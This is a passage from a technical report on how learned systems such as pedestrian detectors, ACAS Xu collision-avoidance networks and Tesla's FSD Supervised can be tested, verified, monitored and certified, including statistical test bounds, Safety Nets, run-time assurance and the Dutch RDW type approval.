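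Changes to the system or its surroundings cause a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A retrained network may fail on images that its predecessor handled correctly.

Finally, a test set gives weaker evidence each time a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 detectors on the same 3,000 images. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, each has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If they fail on unrelated images, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64 per cent. The team can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which doubles the number of images needed to about 6,000. But the correction works only if the team fixed all 20 versions before seeing any results.

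### From a safety target to a miss rate

A system with a demanding safety target can require much less of its network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the network's target for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Its camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them.

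The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each miss is independent and has probability q, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. With q = 0.1, the chance of 7 or more misses is about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows. The highest q that meets the target is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which engineers can measure.

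Pai calculates the number of test images using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a rate measured on independent samples is likely to be from the true rate. Testers need at least 26,393 independent samples to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two rates differ by more than 0.012.

However, 12 consecutive images of one sign aren't independent. If 1 sign in 100 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, the system fails on at least 1 per cent of signs, 50 times the target, even if the average miss rate per image is well below 0.1. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them. To verify them, testers must check the complete component on real image sequences. By the failure-free formula, that takes about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign, a large but feasible test.

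### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. The initial probabilities are together called the prior. When the tests contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify every probability in it.

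Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor mainly states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. To claim a rate of at most p after n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. The assessor's confidence after the test is then

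> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate in the RAND report, and an assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the vehicles' rate is no higher than the human one. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that the vehicles meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death. One who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million. The classical figure is 275 million.

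The shorter distance depends on the assessor being 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. A proof can contribute, but it doesn't supply the 90 per cent figure. To estimate that, they propose checking how many similar systems with similar proofs later turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but learned components have hardly any such history.

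Failures also greatly increase the mileage the method requires. After 43 deaths, the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs about 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation.

Moving to a new city weakens the evidence too. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that it is at least as safe in another. The car then needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city can require more because the assessor had strong confidence in the engineering goal for the first city, but has only a comparison with the first city for the second.

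Test logs must also be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor assumes only a minimum probability for the two kinds of failure combined, and the monitor then misses one danger. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that assumption allows that good monitors may raise false alarms but never miss a danger. Under that prior, one miss rules out a good monitor, so no number of later successes can restore confidence.

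If the log records only "one failure", the same calculation gives a finite number of further successes needed. Having less information can therefore make the assessor more confident, which is why Salako and Muhammad warn that even a cautious use of coarse data can be dangerously optimistic. An assessor can avoid the dead end by justifying a separate minimum for each kind of failure. Even a detailed log needs interpretation, though. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone must work out what would have happened without the braking.

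### Bounds from learning theory

The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for can put an upper limit on a network's error without a large separate test set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the same sample is used both to fit the model and to estimate its error, and the bounds have to allow for this. For large networks, the classical bounds are usually vacuous, meaning they guarantee no better accuracy than random guessing.

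Researchers have made progress by using properties of the trained network. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave the first useful guarantee for realistic networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They relied on compression, because a network that a short file can describe can memorise less of its training data. But the guarantee applies only to the compressed network, not the original.

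Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of the original network instead. They divide the space of possible images into regions, count the training images in each, and calculate how far the true error could exceed the training error. They report useful bounds for all 30 ImageNet networks they examined, with up to 600 million parameters. For one vision transformer with a measured error of 20 per cent, they guarantee a true error of at most about 30 per cent.

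Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, nevertheless classify these region-based bounds as vacuous. The disagreement may be partly due to the amount of data, since the region-based bound loosens considerably with less of it. Than and Phan had 1.2 million training images, while some of Bazinet and colleagues' comparisons use much smaller datasets, such as CIFAR-10.

Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler substitute whose error rate has a tight upper bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the real network on new, unlabelled data. If the substitute errs on at most 5 per cent of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3 per cent, the real network errs on at most 8 per cent. This works for any network, as long as the new data come from the conditions of use.

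For language models, the guarantees are still weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures error in bits per token, where lower is better. Its upper bound on the error of the small version of GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. With less data for the calculation, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing, so it guarantees nothing useful.

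A fresh test set gives a much tighter limit on a network's error than a generalisation bound does. If a network errs on 20 per cent of 50,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below about 20.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Generalisation bounds are therefore most useful when labelled test data are scarce. Both methods describe average error on inputs similar to those already collected, and an average error of several per cent is far from a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

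### A statistical certificate for black boxes

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems by sampling, without seeing inside them. A public authority sets a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, and the developer then has to show that its failure probability is below that maximum. They argue that existing AI laws require risk to be acceptable without giving a number, and that their scheme would force authorities to choose one openly.

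The developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of one image and records the network's highest score for any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of images from one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's maximum. Unlike randomized smoothing, RoMA assesses the original network and covers only random disturbances, not the worst possible one.

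Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency brake exposed to glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They report no measurements from the procedure, and their evidence for its accuracy comes from earlier studies. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1 percentage point from exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test on text with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 points of the true values, even though the formal guarantee did not apply because the scores were not normally distributed.

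These results don't support the target that Levy and Perl choose for the brake, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. An error of 1 percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion. Reducing the Hoeffding margin alone to one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the network never failed. At a million images a second, that would take over 70,000 years. The authority would also have to convert a probability per disturbed image into a rate per hour.

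RoMA needs far fewer samples because it extrapolates from the fitted curve, but a curve that fits a few thousand scores may be badly wrong about events that occur once in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, and an unsafe system could therefore be certified. gRoMA also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the detector misses without any disturbance. The scheme could be useful for modest targets, such as one failure in 100 under specified noise, but developers would still need to test the detector's ordinary miss rate separately.

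### Searching for violations

Random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures. Falsification is a deliberate search for them, using a simulator and a formal specification. Engineers turn the specification into a number that shows how close a run came to violating it. For the brake, this could be the gap between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops, with a negative value meaning a collision.

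Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. In a simulation with the sun high, the detector recognises the pedestrian after 0.3 seconds and the car stops 7.3 metres short. With a lower sun, detection takes 0.7 seconds and the gap shrinks to 2.9 metres. A random tester would record both runs as successes. A falsification program uses the shrinking gap to guide its search, lowering the sun further until detection takes a full second and the car hits the pedestrian. The program needs only the results of each run, so it can test the camera, network and brakes together, which is far beyond what most verifiers can do.

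Engineers can describe the situations to search in a scenario language such as Scenic, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. A short Scenic program might place a pedestrian behind a parked van, at a random distance between 25 and 40 metres, under a random sky. The simulator can generate as many scenes from this program as the engineers want. If they sample the scenes at random, they can apply the failure-free formula, but the result holds only for the mixture of scenes the program describes. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical foundations for scenario-based tests, including rules for when to stop and ways to judge whether a simulation is realistic.

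A guided search doesn't support even that limited claim, because the program uses earlier results to choose its next tests instead of sampling from the conditions of use. A thousand runs without a collision may mean that the brake is safe or that the search missed the cases where it fails. SobolBox's false reports in the verification competition came from searches of this kind that found no failure.

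A single collision shows that the simulated car lacks the property, however many runs succeeded before it. Engineers must still check that a flaw in the simulator didn't cause the failure, for example by recreating the scene on a test track with a low sun and a pedestrian dummy.

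## How can a proof or a safeguard become certification evidence?

The small collision-avoidance networks that verifiers use as a benchmark began as an attempt to fit a huge table of decisions into an aircraft's computer. Researchers have since proved properties of these networks, built a safeguard against their errors and drafted an argument for certifying the result, but each step left a certifier with further questions.

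### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft, called the intruder, and advise how to avoid it. ACAS Xa advises the pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns.

The developers work out the advice in advance. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and give each advisory a in each state s a score:

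> Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R penalises near collisions and alerts, T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ discounts later events. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ in each. A program repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advisory with the highest score.

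The resulting table for ACAS Xu's turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that thinning out the grid reduced the table by a factor of 180. That still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics could hold about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Simpler compression was enough for ACAS Xa, but not for this table.

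Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. With an ordinary measure of error, the network kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories. When the training put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the best advisory, the network kept 90 to 94 per cent.

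This network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. The team replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one ran at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks led to 1.45 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table did. An earlier set of 45 networks did worse than the table, with 1.85 near collisions per 10,000. The simulations were useful for choosing between designs, but they covered only a finite number of encounters.

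### The ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues checked 45 prototype networks of this kind. Each has five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no action needed) and weak and strong turns to either side. In these networks, a lower score is better.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
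|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
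| 4. The same, with a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5. With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. With an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
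| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. With a nearby intruder, the advice changes from "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. With a distant intruder and previous advice of "strong left", the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex completed 166 of the 171 checks, with 130 proofs and 36 violations. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property wrongly made no allowance for this. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs had no strict guarantee against rounding errors.

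Today's verifiers are much faster, but proving all ten properties would still not show that the networks are safe to use. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft using the network immediately began a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 20 feet sideways before then. The network could therefore satisfy property 3 and still give its first warning far too late.

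Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). A certifier would need to know whether following the system's advice keeps two aircraft apart for a whole encounter.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

ACAS X was still partly under development and not fully public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified, open-source systems. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) uses 40 networks to advise turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) uses nine to advise climbs and descents. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then used closed-loop reachability analysis to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. They defined a near collision as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

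The researchers proved that both systems prevent near collisions under certain assumptions. The VCAS proof assumed that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once, with an acceleration within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. When they allowed a difference of 6, the method could no longer rule out a near collision. The first HCAS proof assumed that the intruder flies exactly straight and that the aircraft turns at exactly the expected rate. To allow either aircraft's turn rate to deviate by 0.2 degrees per second, the researchers had to train new networks that gave more alerts.

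Other realistic changes made the proofs fail:

- If the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, VCAS could keep reversing its advice until the aircraft came too close. A rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof.
- If HCAS's estimate of the intruder's position could be wrong by 5 per cent, the method could not rule out endless reversals between left and right.
- If both aircraft flew at the same speed, the method could not prove HCAS safe.

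A failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. But a certifier would have to account for pilot delay and sensor error. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead analyzes VCAS using a model that assigns probabilities to the aircraft's movements. Its guarantees are about the probability of a near collision, so they depend on the model's probabilities being right.

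### Storing the network's mistakes

Safety Nets avoid the need for a perfect network. Engineers treat the original table as the specification and keep the correct answer wherever the network disagrees with it. They proceed as follows:

1. They train the network on every state in the table.
2. They run it on every state again and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. For each disagreement, they save the state and the table's advisory in a separate store.
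4. In flight, the system consults the store first. If the current state is there, it gives the saved advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

If the table had 1,000 states and the network got 980 right, the store would hold 20 entries and the combined system would get all 1,000 right. A worse network would only need a larger store. Engineers also don't need separate test data, because the network has to reproduce a known table, not handle new cases.

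Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a million bytes:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
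| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. By that comparison, the Safety Nets are about 860 times smaller for HCAS and 18 times smaller for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X, and their own tables are smaller. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, the HCAS table takes about 41 megabytes and the VCAS table 1.22 gigabytes, so the Safety Nets are only about eight times smaller than the table for HCAS and five times smaller for VCAS.

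Even those figures favor the Safety Nets, because the tables hold a score for every advisory, while these Safety Nets return only the best one. A plain list with one byte per state would hold the same information in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB. The experiment therefore shows how to correct every known error, but not yet that a network is the best way to save memory.

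The full ACAS Xu system would be a harder test. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They warn against using their results to predict the size of a real product.

### Between the grid points

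Aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point, so the DLR system rounds each measurement to the nearest one before it uses the store or the network. HCAS has a grid point for every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that can move its apparent position by more than 3,000 feet. The system gives the table's advice for the rounded position, but nobody has proved that this advice is right for the actual position.

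An earlier version covers the space between the points. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the space into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network, at every position inside, could give only advisories that the table allows for that box. If it couldn't, the box went into the store. The study covered only fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same height, but there were still 304,000 boxes to check.

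Both versions need a complete table of correct answers. Engineers have one for collision avoidance because they calculated the answers before training the network. They have no such table for networks that work from camera images, such as those used in the runway detector or the emergency brake.

Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is good. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table itself led to some near collisions, and a perfect copy would do the same. The case of equal speeds is another example. It is the only case the DLR's HCAS covers, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their own networks safe in it.

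Validating the advice is a separate task. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulations that compared a changed version of ACAS Xa with the older system, TCAS II, in close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace in March 2025 and is in service. That approval doesn't cover HCAS, VCAS or their networks, which are research prototypes.

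### From results to a safety case

A certifier needs an explanation of how a verifier's output, a store of corrections and a set of simulations fit together, and a safety case provides it. It starts with a main claim, such as "this controller is acceptably safe for this drone in this airspace", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also gives the reasons why the evidence is enough for each smaller claim and why those claims together establish the main one.

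Damour and colleagues wrote such an argument for their combination of networks and store, which they call a hybrid controller. It has 120 elements and also records "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion might be false. A much simplified version could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The table gives suitable advice | The accepted standard and simulated encounters | Real encounters differ from the simulated ones |
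| The controller follows the table in every box | A proof for each box, or a stored correction | The verifier has a bug |
| The system picks the right box and consults the store correctly | Requirements, code reviews and tests, as for other aircraft software | A measurement error puts the intruder in the wrong box |
| The aircraft runs the network that the engineers verified | Comparisons and tests on the aircraft's computer | Rounding changes the advice when two scores are close |

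The proof directly supports only the second claim. The argument for that claim is strong because the table is the requirement and the check covers all of it. No untested cases remain within the boxes, so engineers don't have to argue, as they normally would, that their tests represent the cases they didn't try. The team still compared the hybrid controller with the original table in simulated encounters, in case the verified properties were incomplete.

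Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, map this kind of argument to the objectives of the joint standard that EUROCAE and SAE are drafting. They stress that the mapping is their own interpretation of the draft and may have to change. It is a proposal for how an applicant could present the evidence, and no authority has approved a system based on it.

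Christensen and colleagues make a similar argument about EASA's objectives. They argue that an exhaustive check leaves no generalisation gap, so an applicant doesn't need the loose bounds from learning theory. This is true for the grid points, but an applicant would still have to justify rounding the inputs that fall between them.

Safety cases for most learned systems cannot rely on a complete table. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for systems whose correct answers nobody knows in advance and for models that change after release. A template can help engineers notice a missing claim, but they still have to find the evidence for it.

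### Certifying what surrounds the network

When engineers can't list a network's mistakes in advance, they can use run-time assurance to try to make those mistakes harmless. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally operates the machine while a runtime monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. The standard ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance for aircraft with functions too complex to assure by conventional means.

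Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents run-time assurance as a response to a gap in certification. Structural coverage helps to show that ordinary software contains no unintended functions, but it can't do this for a neural network. Run-time assurance allows for unexpected behaviour and limits its effects.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 40 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is an ordinary program that brakes. As before, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. A monitor set to switch to the fallback at exactly that distance could act too late, because it checks only ten times a second. Between two checks the car travels just over a metre, and the learned controller might also accelerate. If the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, the monitor must switch when the obstacle is about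 16 metres away.

Engineers can prove that this works without analysing the network. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can still stop in time. At each check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if every state the car could reach before the next check is also in R. A car that starts in R is therefore still in R at every later check. The proof covers the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the car's movement, and it holds whatever the network does.

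A certifier can then ask for the strictest evidence on a few simple parts. The design can also reduce what the network must achieve, as it did for the runway detector. But Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that the aviation literature gives engineers relatively little guidance on how such design choices affect safety requirements and assurance effort.

### Shields and monitors that look ahead

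A shield, or safety filter, corrects individual commands instead of handing over control completely. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes one for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Let u_AI be the AI's command. The filter chooses the command u that minimises

> ‖u − u_AI‖²

while keeping the equipment within its safety limits. If the original command is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

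For example, suppose a robot is h metres from a wall and moving towards it at u metres per second. The filter could enforce the limit u ≤ 0.5h. When the robot is 2 metres from the wall, the filter would reduce a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1 but would allow 0.8. The limit falls in proportion to the distance, so the robot never reaches the wall. This guarantee assumes that the filter always knows h and that the motors respond immediately. A robot that receives a command only once every three seconds could cover the 2 metres before the filter can lower its speed.

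More complex machines need a more complex function in place of h, and researchers often train a neural network to provide it. This function, called a barrier function, is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It must also satisfy a condition that prevents the machine from moving from a safe state to an unsafe one. Engineers then have to verify this second network.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that calculates where the machine could be in the near future and verifies the barrier function only for that region. Covering a grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions would take a trillion checks, while a single path through the same space might need about 100. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

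The monitor must finish each check before the next measurement and look far enough ahead for the fallback to work. If measurements arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, the monitor checks the next 2ε + h seconds. The car in the earlier example takes about 2.1 seconds to stop, so with ten measurements a second the monitor would have to look 2.3 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft. Because the proof is renewed during operation, a certifier can't know beforehand how often the proof will fail and trigger the fallback.

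### Sensors, fallbacks and false alarms

A monitor can react only to dangers that its sensors detect. If the emergency brake's network misses a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network for the distance to obstacles, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too. Engineers could give the monitor its own radar, but they would need evidence that fog, dirt or an unusual object won't make both sensors fail at once. They must also allow for measurement errors. If the radar can overestimate the distance by 2 metres, the monitor has to switch at 18 metres instead of 16.

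The fallback must also be safe when it takes over. A car in a city can usually brake to a stop, but stopping in a motorway lane may be dangerous, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. In the collision-avoidance benchmark described earlier, some aircraft started so close together and descended so fast that even the strongest permitted climb came too late. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while a safe option remains, when the learned controller may still be performing well.

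A monitor that acts earlier also intervenes needlessly more often. Suppose that in every million kilometres a car's monitor prevents 10 collisions but also brakes needlessly 1,000 times. If one in 100 of those stops causes another car to hit it from behind, the monitor causes as many collisions as it prevents. Its proof could still be correct, because it covers only collisions with obstacles ahead.

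Changing course repeatedly can also be dangerous. In VCAS, reversals combined with a slow pilot to allow near collisions. Engineers can require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time, but it may then remain in control after conditions have changed. They therefore have to test how the whole system behaves when it switches, including how people nearby react. At the rate in the example, a test fleet would stop needlessly about once every 1,000 kilometres, so engineers could measure this drawback long before they had enough data on serious collisions.

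## Can a learned system be approved without a formal proof?

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved a driver assistance system in which a neural network steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes tests, driving data and a review of statistics, but no formal proof, which the rules for such systems don't require.

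### Type approval and the exemption

In the European Union, manufacturers need type approval, a form of certification, from a national authority before a new type of vehicle can go on the road. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components, and it treats a driver assistance system as a component.

UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. FSD Supervised does not meet all of them. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for the approval, the company requests exemptions that would let the system:

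- start manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, on any road, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided that it can monitor the driver visually;
- start them even when it has detected that the driver is inattentive;
- exceed the limits on sideways acceleration;
- in certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

Tesla argues that its network is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it learns from human driving and chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". This is only partly convincing. Nobody can check a network's weights against a traffic rule, but the limits at issue apply to the car's behavior. Engineers can measure sideways acceleration whatever software causes it, and a safety filter could cap it. Tesla also says the rules restrict the system's usability and comfort, so the exemptions are partly a product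 choice.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation allows authorities to approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the applicant must show that the technology provides at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the current requirements. An authority can first grant provisional approval for its own country. Other countries may recognise that approval, and a committee of member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole Union. Much of the dispute over FSD Supervised is about what its safety should be compared with.

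### What RDW approved

The approval covered version 2026.3.6 of the software, according to The Next Web (2026), and was at first valid only in the Netherlands. RDW stresses that a car with FSD Supervised is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they remain responsible and must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. The system warns inattentive drivers, and if the inattention continues, they temporarily can't switch it on.

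RDW therefore had to judge the network, the monitoring and the driver together. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 kilometres and drivers correct 999 out of 1,000 mistakes, leaving one uncorrected mistake every million kilometres. If a better network makes a mistake only once every 10,000 kilometres, drivers may pay less attention. If they then correct only 98 out of 100 mistakes, one goes uncorrected every 500,000 kilometres, and the car is more dangerous with the better network.

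Tesla similarly argues that the system's safety doesn't depend on flawless driving, because monitoring and driver education are part of the design. By the same reasoning, the approval can't simply carry over to a car without a driver. Electrek (2026) contrasts Tesla's system with the driverless taxis that Waymo is preparing for London, which would have no human driver to correct a mistake.

### What RDW examined

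RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. It carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours. The conditions included busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW's explanation does not list track scenarios, pass marks or collision rates.

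It's unclear how much of that distance RDW drove itself. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* attributes an earlier figure of 1.6 million test kilometres to Tesla. RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts "independently reviewed" the company's statistical analysis. It doesn't say whether those experts recalculated the results from the raw data.

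As its baseline, RDW used the newest Tesla models without FSD Supervised that meet European safety rules. This sensibly avoids crediting the software with the benefits of a newer car or of emergency braking. But Tesla describes its European test cars as an engineering fleet, and its engineers may supervise the system more carefully than customers would. RDW does not explain whether it allowed for this difference.

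Tesla's own figures are more detailed, but they are the maker's evidence and not RDW's findings:

| | RDW | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| **European road data** | 1.8 million km | More than 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million km) in eight countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system's performance |
| **Tests** | More than 1,000 test runs of its own | More than 230,000 encounters with features such as crossings and traffic lights in six cities; over 99% passed, with no safety-critical events |
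| **Comparison** | European test cars against the newest Teslas without the system | North American Teslas using the system against manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
| **Published result** | "At least as safe" as other driver assistance systems | 40 to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road |

Tesla's system passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests, which implies about 77 failures. Tesla counted none of them as safety-critical, but they show why the approval depends on a driver.

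Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Weather alone could make the system look safer than it is. Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres on dry roads and four times on wet roads, whether or not the system is on. If 95 per cent of the distance driven with the system on is on dry roads, but only 70 per cent of the distance driven manually is, the crash rates are 1.15 and 1.9 per million kilometres. The system would appear to prevent 39 per cent of crashes even though it prevents none. Tesla separates its results by type of road, which removes some of this bias, and describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

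The European distance is also too short to show much about serious crashes. At the American rates in the RAND report, human drivers would have about two reported crashes in 1.8 million kilometres, and one death in about 150 million kilometres.

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the same American rates, human drivers would have had about 28 reported crashes over that distance. RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant incidents", but the record would be impressive if the term included every such crash.

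### The disputed statistics

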